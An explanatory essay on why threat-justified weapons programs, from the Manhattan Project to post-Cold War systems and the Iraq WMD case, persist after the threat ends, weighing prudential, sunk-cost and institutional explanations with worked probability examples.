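# Why weapons programs justified by an enemy threat persist after the threat disappears

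## What it means for a threat to end and a program to continue

The Manhattan Project, the American-led program that built the first atomic bombs, grew out of a fear that Nazi Germany would build one before the Allies did. By November 1944 Allied investigators in Europe had concluded that Germany had no bomb and little prospect of one. The project continued at full speed, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no serious nuclear program.

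Governments have done much the same with other weapons. They start a program because they believe an enemy is building the weapon, and they continue it after learning that the enemy never built it, has given it up, or no longer exists. The pattern also bears on artificial intelligence, since some people defend its rapid development by pointing to a rival. The essay *Are you really in a race?* warns that well-meaning people who work on AI may one day back an all-out national effort against an opponent who is not racing, as the atomic scientists did.

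### Justifications and causes

A threat combines a rival's weapon, or its work towards one, with the rival's intention to use that weapon or extract concessions with it. A threat-justified program is a weapons program whose sponsors defend it mainly by pointing to a rival's weapons or intentions. They may make that defence in public, before a closed committee or only to each other, since even a government that hides a program has to justify it to the officials who fund it.

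This definition concerns the reasons sponsors give for a program, not what keeps it going. A minister can sincerely fear the enemy while running a program that would continue without that fear, because factories are half built, staff are on the payroll and generals already have plans for the weapon. One way to separate justification from cause is to ask what changes when the justification disappears. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Manhattan Project's Los Alamos laboratory, recalled in a memoir excerpted by the Nuclear Museum that he asked to leave once it was evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. The project as a whole changed very little, so the German threat cannot have been the only thing sustaining it by then, unless the people in charge did not believe that the Germans had given up.

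### How threats end

A threat ends when the rival's program is absent, abandoned, renounced or defeated, whether or not the other side knows it. Threats end in at least four ways, which leave very different evidence.

Sometimes the rival never ran a serious program. Germany did modest reactor research and decided in 1942 against a crash effort to build a bomb. This kind of ending is hard to confirm because the evidence consists of things investigators fail to find, and they may have looked in the wrong place. The same essay on mistaken races adds two American cases from the Cold War. In the mid-1950s, intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956 and produced only 93 in total. The second case was the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in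 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred within about three years. By June 1961 a new estimate put the actual number at four, against about forty American ICBMs. The missile figures come from Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem as an analyst at the RAND Corporation.

A rival may also renounce the weapon openly. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* of 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, confine its research to defensive measures and arrange to dispose of its stocks, without requiring the Soviet Union to do the same. Such an announcement is hard to verify, however. The decision behind it, which the State Department has published as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, allowed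 research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where defence required it, so some laboratories could continue work that a suspicious foreigner might interpret as either defensive or offensive. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. But *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* recounts that when the American and Soviet governments settled the text of the treaty banning these weapons, they removed the on-site verification that Britain had proposed.

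A threat ends most visibly when the enemy state collapses, as the Soviet Union did in 1991. But the Soviet arsenal outlived the state that had built it, so the future remained uncertain. When Bush (1992), in his *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*, declared the Cold War won, he also offered further American cuts if the former Soviet republics would eliminate their land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

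The end of a threat is hardest to detect when the rival hides it. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led body that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, judged in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and its accompanying findings that Saddam Hussein had ended his nuclear program in 1991, destroyed his undeclared chemical weapons that same year and abandoned his biological program around the end of 1995. Iraq told United Nations inspectors about part of this destruction in March 1992 but, according to the Iraq Survey Group, kept concealing the biological part. A government that has lied about having a weapon is unlikely to be believed when it no longer has one. Saddam also hoped to rebuild some of his weapons once sanctions ended, so whether the threat had ended depends on whether "the threat" meant the weapons themselves or his intention to have them.

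### Forms of persistence

A program persists if its funding and work continue after the threat ends, whether at full scale, at reduced scale or under a new purpose. A threat can end without the other side knowing, so some programs persist out of ignorance. The Americans who built missiles in 1959 against a Soviet fleet that did not exist were acting on the best estimates they had. Persistence is harder to explain once good evidence has reached people with the power to stop the program.

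The Manhattan Project persisted at full scale. Bush's 1992 speech contains examples of the other two forms, along with an outright cancellation. The B-2, a stealth bomber designed to reach targets in the Soviet Union, persisted at reduced scale, with Bush stopping production after the 20 aircraft for which procurement had begun. He cancelled the small ICBM, a light single-warhead missile. He asked Congress to keep funding the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile defence effort that the Reagan administration had begun with Soviet missiles in mind, arguing that "too many people in too many countries" now had access to nuclear arms.

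That last argument is a new rationale, a reason for the program that replaces the original threat after it has gone. A new rationale need not be a pretext, since missile technology does spread, and a defence that could never have stopped a Soviet attack might stop a much smaller one. But the timing raises the question of whether anyone would have started the program for the new reason alone.

The forms overlap in practice. The Manhattan Project both kept its full scale and acquired a new target. A mission can also continue after its program is canceled. In a fact sheet issued with Bush's speech, the White House (1992) paired the end of the small ICBM with better guidance and a longer service life for the existing Minuteman III missiles. The small ICBM's intended job passed to an older weapon, so the cancellation counts as the end of a program but not of a mission.

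### The main cases

The dates below mark either when a threat ended or when decision-makers first had sound evidence that it had, even if some of them disputed the evidence. The second kind of date is often a matter of judgement.

| Program | Stated threat | Threat ended | Decision-makers could have known | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A German atomic bomb | June 1942 | End of 1943, from British intelligence; November 1944, from captured German sites | Full scale, then a new purpose: use against Japan |
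| American ICBM build-up | A large Soviet lead in ICBMs | 1958, when the Soviet leadership decided against a build-up | June 1961 | American officials made clear in October 1961 that they knew there was no gap; deployment continued |
| Soviet biological weapons program | American biological weapons | November 1969; stocks destroyed 1971–72 | November 1969, from a public statement, with no inspections to confirm it | A large expansion, approved at the end of 1971 |
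| B-2 bomber | The Soviet Union | 1991 | 1991 | Reduced scale: production to stop at 20 aircraft |
| Small ICBM | The Soviet Union | 1991 | 1991 | Cancelled in January 1992 |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Soviet missiles | 1991 | 1991 | New purpose: defence against limited attacks |
| American campaign against Iraq's weapons | Iraqi nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | 1991; about 1996 for the biological program | In part from March 1992; more fully after inspectors returned in November 2002 | Invasion in March 2003 |

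Iraq differs from the other cases because what persisted was a policy of sanctions and then war, not an American weapons program. It belongs with them because belief in a rival's weapons was likewise used to justify the policy. Its second date is also the most debatable. *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (Arms Control Today, 2004) noted that the Survey Group's findings were consistent with those of the inspectors who had been in Iraq from November 2002 until the invasion. This supports the inspectors, though their case would have been harder to make in the winter of 2002.

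The Soviet case is the most extreme, because the program grew after its rival had publicly given up its own. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, nobody outside can say when the program closed, or whether it did. The three American systems of 1991 had the same enemy and lost it at the same time, but they had three different outcomes, so the disappearance of the threat cannot alone decide whether a program survives.

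### Four explanations and what each predicts

A program's continuation is weak evidence for any one explanation, because every proposed explanation was devised to account for it. The explanations differ in what they predict will happen when people learn that the threat has gone.

On the prudential account, leaders keep a program because they cannot be sure that the threat has gone for good, and wrongly ending the program would do more harm than keeping it. If this is right, we should expect leaders to try to verify that the threat has ended, and to shrink the program as their doubts shrink. Whatever remains should look like a hedge, a capability kept in case a threat returns or has been missed. Leaders who show no interest in better intelligence, or who continue at full scale after they have stopped doubting, fit this account badly.

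Sunk costs may also keep a program going, because stopping would turn the money and effort already spent into a visible waste. If this is why a program continues, news that the threat has disappeared should end it in its first year but make almost no difference a few months before completion. However, a program near completion also costs little to finish, so an official who ignored past spending might still finish it. Late persistence is therefore weak evidence of sunk-cost reasoning unless the sponsors themselves argue from what they have spent.

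The institutional explanation is that a program creates a constituency of military services, laboratories, contractors, workers and legislators who benefit from it and defend it whatever the enemy does. If so, they should look for a new rationale when the threat disappears. The program's survival should then depend more on the strength of its constituency than on the size of any remaining danger, so one program could continue while another aimed at the same vanished enemy ends.

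Finally, a program may continue because its sponsors also wanted the weapon for a purpose other than meeting the threat. In that case, news that the threat has ended should change little except how they justify the program in speeches. The other purpose should also appear in records from before the threat ended. Checking those records is the best way to distinguish an original purpose from one that a constituency found afterwards, so much of the historical argument about particular programs is about when memoranda were written.

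These explanations can all be true of one program, since a general, a contractor and a physicist may each have a different reason for staying with it. Distinguishing them still matters because they call for different remedies. Better intelligence would help if people honestly doubted that the threat had ended, but not if the program continued because a constituency benefited from it.

### The cases people remember

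A list like the one above is a poor guide to how often programs outlive their threats, because programs that persist leave behind weapons, budgets, memoirs and sometimes wars, which makes them easier to find than a program that was quietly closed and left only a file in an archive. Müller and Schmidt (2010) fairly titled their study of why states give up nuclear weapons work *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation*. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* likewise opens with the complaint that scholars have made surprisingly little effort to explain systematically why a nuclear-armed state would give up its arsenal.

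Stopping a nuclear weapons program appears to be common. In *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War*, Gibbons, Herzog and colleagues (2023) count more than thirty states that began programs and only ten that acquired the bomb. Gibbons and Herzog attribute this to alliances with nuclear-armed states, American pressure, the difficulty of managing such a project, and norms against the weapon, so the count should not be read as twenty-odd governments that stopped because a threat had gone. Stopping can also be partial. In *Never Say Never Again*, Ariel Levite describes "nuclear hedging", a strategy between pursuing the bomb and rolling the effort back. A state that hedges could reasonably be counted as having stopped or as having continued. Levite also warns that scholars pay too little attention to biases in the data they use to study proliferation.

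Collecting examples of mistaken races also introduces a bias in the other direction, because a mistaken race is by definition one in which one side overestimated the other. *Are you really in a race?* acknowledges that there were underestimates too, such as the American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, which it did four years after the war. An official who remembers that error has some reason to distrust good news about an enemy.

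Programs also sometimes end while the threat remains. When Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union had an active program of its own, and Moscow approved its expansion about two years later.

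## The first explanation: no one could be sure the threat had gone

A government that took the treaty banning biological weapons as proof that Moscow had none would have been badly mistaken. According to the prudential explanation, officials who keep a program going are mostly guarding against this kind of mistake, and they look foolish only in hindsight.

### The case for caution

In 1994 the United States completed its first review of nuclear policy since the end of the Cold War. The Department of Defense (1995) set out the reasoning in its annual report, under the heading "Lead but hedge". For years officials had defended nuclear weapons as the answer to a massive Warsaw Pact attack on Western Europe, but the department conceded that it could no longer identify an equivalent threat to vital American interests. The United States would therefore lead by cutting its arsenal, and hedge by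 keeping enough weapons to cope if events in Russia went badly.

The department based its case for the hedge on Russia's weapons and did not claim that Russia was hostile. It focused on Russia because only Russia had an arsenal that could physically threaten the survival of American nuclear forces, and it warned that a shift of power to "arch-conservatives" could restore the threat "literally overnight". *Nuclear Forces; Post 1994*, a July 1994 paper by advisers to the commander of American nuclear forces, had similarly argued that while the former Soviet strike forces remained largely intact, American strategy had to guard against their use by a hostile government. This meant shifting the focus of planning from an immediate threat to a potential one.

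Caution makes even more sense when one side could rearm faster than the other could respond. Carey (1994), in *U.S. Adopting New Nuclear Weapons Policy*, reports a briefing by John Deutch, then the deputy defense secretary. Deutch thought Russia was too poor to rebuild the Soviet Union's large conventional forces, even under irresponsible leaders, but he expected it could rebuild warheads sooner and more cheaply. He concluded that the United States could not safely cut its own arsenal quickly.

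American industry might also have been slow to recover. According to the strategic forces chapter of the Department of Defense's *1995 Annual Defense Report* (1995), for the first time since the late 1970s the country was not developing or producing any land-based ballistic missiles, and it expected no new ICBM for at least 15 years. Missile guidance and re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, have few commercial uses, so the people who know how to make them would move to other work. The department slowed production of the Trident II submarine missile, partly to keep its suppliers in business longer, and asked for money to preserve a core of re-entry vehicle specialists.

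Advocates of caution can also point to intelligence failures. In 1976 the director of central intelligence asked a group of outside experts, known as Team B, to reassess the evidence behind the official estimates of Soviet strategic forces. Their report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), found that the estimates had consistently understated the intensity and scope of Soviet programs. It put much of the blame on "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. The introduction to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025), which reprints excerpts, maintains that some of these errors still distort American assessments. But Team B's members were chosen because they took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the intelligence agencies did, and the supposed bomber and missile gaps had overstated Soviet strength.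 This record gives reason to distrust confident estimates in either direction.

### Weighing the two errors

The cautious official compares two possible mistakes, which are continuing a program that nobody needs and stopping one that somebody does. A simple rule captures the comparison. Let *p* be the chance that the rival has the weapon, *L* the loss if it does and you do not, and *C* the cost of continuing. You should continue while

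*p* × *L* > *C*

or, put differently, while *p* is greater than *C* divided by *L*. If the loss is 1,000 and the cost is 20, in whatever units, the threshold is 2%. An official who is 95% sure that the rival has nothing should therefore carry on, since a 5% chance of losing 1,000 amounts to an expected loss of 50. This is why a historian and a minister can read the same file, agree about what it probably means and still disagree about whether the program should have stopped.

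Much depends on the size of *L*, which should include only the harm that your own weapon would prevent, since some of the damage from a rival's weapon would happen anyway. Other defences also reduce *L*. The Department of Defense argued in its account of the 1994 review that conventional forces able to respond to chemical, biological and nuclear threats would make the United States less dependent on nuclear weapons, which amounts to lowering *L* without any change in what the rival has. *Nuclear Forces; Post 1994* was more sceptical. It argued that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who believed that conventional means could always deter chemical and biological attacks, which in effect sets *L* high until somebody shows that it is low.

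A cruder version of the prudential argument doesn't multiply the loss by its probability. In an interview for PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind read out his account of how Vice President Dick Cheney reacted to the possibility that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaida obtain a nuclear weapon. If the chance was 1%, Cheney reportedly said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". With the numbers above, a 1% chance gives an expected loss of 10, so under the ordinary rule a program that costs 20 would end. Under Cheney's rule the full loss counts as certain, so the program would continue at any cost up to 1,000.

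The ordinary rule can account for a nuclear attack on a city being far worse than the example allows, so the scale of the loss is not a reason to adopt Cheney's doctrine. If *L* is 5,000, a 1% chance gives an expected loss of 50 and the program continues, without anyone having to pretend that the attack is certain. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) makes the more damaging point that nearly anything has a 1% chance of happening, and that the Bush administration plainly did not react to every such danger as if it were certain. Officials who use the doctrine must therefore be choosing among threats on some other ground, and the doctrine lets them avoid defending that choice with analysis.

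### What an empty search proves

The rule needs a value for *p*, which should change as evidence comes in. When officials update it, they face the problem of proving a negative, which people often express as "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence."

The saying is false as a general principle. Writers credit it to Dugald Bell, a nineteenth-century geologist, yet Bell argued from missing evidence in 1897. He denied that the sea had once covered a large area of land, because such a flood would have left traces in innumerable places and geologists had found hardly any. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* explains that the strength of such evidence depends on how likely the thing was to leave signs if it existed. Failing to find a large uranium plant, which is hard to miss, is therefore stronger evidence of absence than failing to find a few easily hidden vials of a pathogen.

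Suppose a rival has a program in 500 of 1,000 situations, so *p* starts at 50%. A search finds a real program 90% of the time and never reports one that does not exist. It will miss 50 of the 500 programs and also find nothing in the 500 cases without one. A program therefore exists in 50 of the 550 cases where the search found nothing, so one empty search reduces *p* to 9.1%. A second, independent search of the same quality will miss 5 of those 50 programs, leaving 5 among 505 cases, or 1.0%. With a threshold of 2%, the program built in response to the rival should continue after the first empty search and stop after the second.

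Now suppose the rival hides so well that a search finds a real program only 10% of the time. The first search misses 450 of the 500 real programs, and *p* falls only to 47%.

| Chance that a search finds a real program | *p* after one empty search | *p* after two | Empty searches needed to get below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 2 |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 6 |
| 10% | 47% | 45% | 37 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

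Two officials can therefore start with the same opinion, read the same reports that found no weapons, and reach very different conclusions only because they disagree about how good the rival is at hiding weapons. American officials who assumed that Iraq was concealing its weapons correspond to the table's lower rows.

The calculation also assumes that the searches are independent. If two agencies rely on the same informant, or photograph the same sites from the same satellite, the second search will probably miss whatever the first missed, and *p* may stay close to 9%. An official can reasonably ask for a different kind of evidence before accepting that the threat has gone, as General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, did when he declined to rely on British intelligence about Germany.

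### When no evidence would count

In the bottom row of the table, the argument for caution cannot be disproved. If officials assume that a search could never find the threat, finding nothing will not change their minds. They may even treat the lack of evidence as a sign of how well the enemy is hiding.

Team B came close to treating the failure to observe a weapon as a reason to suspect that it existed. It was considering whether the Soviet Union could find American missile submarines in the open ocean. According to every official estimate since 1971, the Soviets could not do so on the necessary scale. Team B pointed to heavy Soviet spending on the problem and wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might have deployed some systems that did not depend on sound, and would deploy more within a few years.

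This cannot be right on its own under the rules of probability. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* explains that the probability of a hypothesis before looking for evidence must lie between its probability if the evidence is found and its probability if it is not. If seeing a Soviet detection system would have made Team B more confident that one existed, not seeing one should have made them less confident, if only slightly.

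Team B had more to go on than a lack of evidence. It cited a large Soviet research effort dating from the mid-1960s, and it argued that American analysts understood the relevant physics too poorly to recognise success if they saw it. The second point is a legitimate reason to think a search would often fail. Team B's firmest conclusion was only that the chance of Soviet success was not zero. The Senate Intelligence Committee later examined the episode and judged that some of the team's criticisms of the official estimates were valid, especially certain technical ones.

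The difference between caution and an unfalsifiable belief is whether officials judge how good a search is before or after they see its results. A government that has built a weapon knows roughly how much factory space, electricity and staff the work requires, so it can estimate in advance how often a search should find a similar effort. An official who lowers that estimate after each search that finds nothing, with no new information about how the rival hides its work, is protecting the belief that the threat remains.

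### The dangers of continuing

The rule also omits the dangers of running a weapons program, including accidents, theft and the chance of provoking the rival into building what it had given up. If we add these as a term *R*, the program should continue only while *p* × *L* is greater than *C* + *R*. If *R* is 80 in the earlier example, the threshold rises from 2% to 10%, and the program should stop after the first good search instead of the second.

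Official documents contain some evidence that *R* is more than zero. The Department of Defense's 1995 report praises the Mark 21 warhead for features that reduce the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion and keep molten plutonium from leaking in a fire. It also mentions the retirement of an air-launched missile whose warheads lacked many of the newer safety features. Deutch told reporters that American handling of nuclear weapons would influence how the Russians handled theirs. If so, a large American hedge could encourage a Russian one, giving each government better grounds for suspecting the other.

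Defenders of a program can answer that stopping is dangerous too. The Department of Defense listed reassuring allies and preventing proliferation among its reasons for keeping American nuclear commitments abroad, presumably because an ally that lost this protection might want a bomb of its own. *R* should therefore be the danger of continuing minus the danger of stopping, and it could be negative for some programs. This correction is fair, but it means that prudence alone favors neither continuing nor stopping. Anyone who appeals to prudence has to estimate both dangers, and an official who counts only the danger of stopping has assumed that the program should continue.

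### Why prudence favours a hedge

Caution may justify keeping only part of a program, so there can be good reason to shrink it well before there is good reason to abolish it. Suppose the full program costs 20 and prevents the entire loss of 1,000, while a smaller program, kept as a hedge, costs 5 and prevents 80% of the loss. The hedge is worth having whenever *p* is above about 0.6%. The full program costs 15 more and prevents a further 200 of loss, so it is better only when *p* is above 7.5%. In the earlier example, the full program would be right after one good search had found nothing, when *p* is 9.1%, and the hedge would be right after two, when *p* is 1.0%.

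The American hedge plan of 1994 called for 14 submarines, each carrying 24 Trident II missiles with five warheads apiece, or 1,680 warheads. But each missile could carry eight, so the same submarines had room for about 1,000 more. The Air Force could also return the B-1 bomber, which was losing its nuclear role, to nuclear missions if it had enough time. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the policy let Washington either speed up its reductions or recall warheads from reserve. Meanwhile, annual spending on strategic nuclear forces had fallen from $47.8 billion in 1984 to $13.5 billion in 1994, in constant dollars. Starting from 1984 makes the cut look somewhat larger, because that year was in the middle of the Reagan administration's modernization program, but a fall of that size is what one would expect if officials were adjusting to a smaller threat.

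Defenders of full-scale work can reply that some weapons do not allow a cheap hedge. A country can store an arsenal it already has, but an unfinished bomb project gives no protection, and a team that disperses may take years to reassemble. For such a project, the hedge prevents much less than 80% of the loss, so the full program becomes the better choice at a lower *p*. The reply is strongest for a weapon that nobody has yet built.

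Critics of the 1994 review thought even the hedge was too large. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) called the review "disappointingly retroactive". The force it chose also lasted longer than its planners had expected. *The 1994 Nuclear Posture Review* (2005) notes that the Bush administration adopted the same force structure in December 2001, which would keep it in place for nearly 19 years. Kristensen, in *Nuclear Policy Paper Embraces Clinton Era “Lead and Hedge” Strategy*, found that a later paper from the Defense and Energy departments revived the "lead and hedge" slogan but showed little sign of leading. That paper added China, regional states and terrorists to Russia as reasons for hedging.

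A weapons program that lasts for decades may still be an honest hedge, because even a small chance of a very large loss can justify a cheap precaution for that long. Inspectors can look for weapons that exist now, but they cannot search for a government that may come to power in ten years. When officials hedge against a rival's return, the chance of that loss, *p*, depends on future events, so searches that find nothing cannot reduce it to zero.

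## The second explanation: sunk costs and escalation of commitment

Besides defending a weapon as a hedge against future threats, sponsors argue that a government that has already spent billions on a project cannot stop now. In November 1981, when Congress was reviewing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal, Senator Jeremiah Denton called it an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars" to end a project that had already absorbed $1.1 billion. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, use his remark to illustrate a tendency to continue something because of the money, effort or time already put into it. The money already spent is a sunk cost, which no later decision can recover. When people put in still more because of what they have already spent, psychologists call it escalation of commitment.

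### Counting only what is left

A government can avoid this mistake by continuing a program only if the benefit of finishing it exceeds the remaining cost. Suppose a weapon costs $10 billion to build, and the government has spent $9 billion when the threat ends. The finished weapon would have been worth $12 billion. If it is now worth only $0.8 billion, the government should stop, because finishing would cost another $1 billion. If it is still worth $2 billion, the government should finish it, even though a $10 billion program would not have been worth starting for a weapon of that value.

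The same news should therefore lead to different decisions at different stages:

| Spent so far | Left to spend | Weapon now worth 6 | Weapon now worth 2 | Weapon now worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 5 | 5 | Finish | Stop | Stop |
| 9 | 1 | Finish | Finish | Stop |

Continuing a program late in its development may therefore not be a mistake. In the bottom row, only finishing the weapon worth 0.8 is clearly a response to sunk costs.

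The rule also changes the prudential calculation, because the cost of continuing should include only money not yet spent. In the earlier example, with a loss of 1,000 and a cost of 20, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.2% once the government has spent 18 and has only 2 left to spend. An official who sees a 0.5% chance that the rival has anything should therefore refuse to start the program but finish it if it is already nine-tenths built.

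Sponsors can easily understate what is left to spend, however, because a weapon keeps costing money after delivery. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016), a guide to the American law on cost overruns, cites estimates that operating and supporting a system takes two-thirds or more of its lifetime cost. By those estimates, a weapon that costs 10 to build will cost at least another 20 to run, so a program that looks 90% paid for still has at least 21 to spend. Finishing a weapon worth 2 would then be a bad mistake, unless the 2 already allows for the running costs.

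Payments to contractors, by contrast, favor finishing the weapon. A government that cancels a contract for its own reasons usually owes the contractor a fee, which it would not owe if it finished the weapon. If cancelling costs 0.3, finishing costs only 0.7 more than cancelling, so even the weapon worth 0.8 is worth completing. An official who cites termination fees may therefore be reasoning correctly, if the fees are real and the official is not also counting money already spent.

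### The radar-blank plane

The best-known experiment on sunk costs resembles a weapons program that loses its purpose near completion. Arkes and Blumer asked American college students to imagine running an airline that was putting $10 million into a "radar-blank" plane, one that conventional radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a radar-blank plane that was much faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the money. Another 60 students read a version in which the company had spent nothing on the plane and an employee proposed developing it with the last $1 million of the research funds, and only 10 of them agreed.

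A plane developed for $1 million might be worse, so the experimenters repeated the second version with a budget of $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 students said yes.

The forward-looking rule could account for some of this result, even though it looks like overwhelming evidence of people throwing good money after bad. Students whose company had nearly finished could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million. Students whose company was starting from nothing were offered a $1 million plane for $1 million, or a $10 million plane for $10 million. Someone who expected even a second-best $10 million plane to bring in $2 million could sensibly finish it but decline to start it. Conlon and Garland (1993) made the closely related objection that the experiment cannot separate the effect of money spent from the effect of being nearly finished. Garland and Conlon (1998) added that most case studies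 of real projects have the same defect. The history of weapons programs has it too, because spending and progress usually rise together.

Arkes and Blumer also asked questions that come closer to isolating the effect of money already spent, and these gave weaker results. In one, students imagined that they had cooked two identical TV dinners, bought for $3 and $5, and could eat only one. Sixty-six of the 89 had no preference, while 21 chose the $5 dinner and two chose the $3 one. So the price already paid influenced about a quarter of the students, in a case where either choice left them equally well off.

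In another question, students imagined that they had already paid for two ski trips and had to choose one. Of 61 students, 33 chose a $100 trip over a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more. To test whether the effect is stronger when people's own money is at stake, Arkes and Blumer changed the story so that the student had won a free trip and paid for neither, and 44 of 86 chose the $100 trip. They drew no firm conclusion, but the answers weaken the original result, because about half the students preferred the expensive trip even when there was no sunk cost to recover. Many of them may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

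In the one experiment with real money, a university theatre sold season tickets at a randomly assigned price of $15 (the normal price), $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, the 18 people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The early difference was statistically significant in a test for an effect in the predicted direction only, but would have narrowly missed significance in a test for an effect in either direction. The sunk cost effect may well be real, but a difference of less than one play that disappeared within a year is a weak basis for explaining weapons programs that last for decades.

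Knowing about the error does not seem to prevent it. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students whose lectures and textbook had covered sunk costs that semester, and 20 of 61 chose the expensive trip, as did 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics.

### Waste, optimism and responsibility

Arkes and Blumer think people carry on mainly because stopping would mean admitting they had wasted the earlier money. They also draw on prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It holds that people choose by judging outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who has already lost $9 million will hardly feel another $1 million, but would greatly welcome a chance to win the money back. Cancelling makes the loss certain, and people find certain losses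 especially hard to accept.

The spending may also distort how people judge a project's prospects. In another version of the plane question, students whose company had nearly finished the plane put its chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 among students whose company had not begun. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism led to the decision to continue or resulted from it. Similarly, an official in a weapons program might come to believe that the enemy is still dangerous partly because the factory is almost built. That official would sincerely give a prudential reason for continuing, and the documents would record that reason.

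Responsibility for the original decision may matter as much as the money already spent. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students role-play investment decisions, and varied whether the student was responsible for an earlier investment and whether it had turned out well. According to Arkes and Blumer's summary, students who felt responsible for the earlier investment put more money into it if it had failed than if it had succeeded.

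Later attempts to reproduce the result have gone less well. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two, classing one by Białek and colleagues (2021) as a failure and one by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) as mixed. Arkes and Blumer's own evidence on responsibility was also uneven. When they described the nearly finished plane as the project of an "Acme Airline Company" instead of the student's own, the share in favour of finishing it fell from 85% to 64%, still a clear majority.

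### Why officials find it hard to stop

An official who cancels a program has more to lose than a student answering a questionnaire. Canceling a program leads people to ask who approved it and why, while completing it at least produces a weapon to show for the money. In 1945, some leaders of the Manhattan Project feared a congressional inquiry of this kind. That fear can influence even an official who privately accepts that the money is gone, because the inquiry would still be in the future.

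If personal responsibility causes escalation, someone other than the original sponsor should decide whether a program continues. Dunegan tested this advice in a working organisation instead of a classroom and found conditional support for it, but none for the related advice to reduce the risk of project failure. However, governments already replace their ministers and generals fairly often, so a program that survives several sets of leaders probably persists for some reason besides the embarrassment of whoever started it.

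A low initial estimate can keep a program going just as sunk-cost reasoning does, even if nobody commits the sunk-cost fallacy. Suppose a weapon is worth $12 billion, and the government approves it because its sponsors say it will cost $10 billion. After spending that much, the government learns that the full cost is $20 billion. It should never have started, but it should now finish, because another $10 billion will buy a weapon worth $12 billion. Gary Payton, then a senior Air Force official for space programs, explained how such overruns happen in a 2006 presentation described by the Congressional Research Service. In his account, an understated cost leads to a small budget, contractors bid below that budget, and the government keeps changing the work. Five to ten years later, it recognises that the real cost is a multiple of the bid.

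Sponsors may even plan to spend heavily early on so that a program is harder to cancel. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to get plants under construction before opponents could challenge their licences. By that time, he said, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". A government rewards this tactic if it always judges each program separately and counts only future costs and benefits. It may therefore have good reason to occasionally cancel a program worth finishing, if that makes future sponsors more honest about their costs.

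### A law that presumes cancellation

Congress has tried to force the Pentagon to reconsider programs whose costs have run away. It passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act in 1982, after overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile, and named it for its two sponsors, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy. The law now works roughly as follows:

1. Every quarter, the manager of a major program reports its unit cost. One measure divides everything spent on development, procurement and construction by the number of weapons.
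2. If the unit cost has risen at least 15% above the current estimate or 30% above the original one, the program has a "significant" breach, and the Pentagon must tell Congress. At 25% above the current estimate or 50% above the original, the breach is "critical".
3. After a critical breach, the secretary of defense must find out what caused the growth and work out what the program, a modified version of it and the alternatives would cost.
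4. The secretary must then end the program or certify within 60 days that it should continue. Certification means declaring that the program is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the program matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it, and that its managers can control the cost.
5. If the program continues, the Pentagon must restructure it and withdraw its most recent approval, and the program needs a new approval before it can take certain contract actions.

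Congress added the presumption of termination in 2009. None of the certification tests depends on how much the government has already spent, so in this respect the law follows the forward-looking rule. But no test directly requires a secretary to determine whether the enemy still exists, and a secretary can address or avoid that question when considering national security.

The way the law measures unit cost can also make a program look badly managed when the government sensibly buys fewer weapons because a threat has shrunk. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon cut its order of Small Diameter Bombs from 24,000 to 12,600 because it expected to need fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the official unit cost rose by 17%, enough for a significant breach, because the development money already spent was spread over fewer bombs. In the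 defense authorization act for fiscal year 2012, Congress exempted programs from the withdrawal of approval when such a change in quantity was the main cause of the breach.

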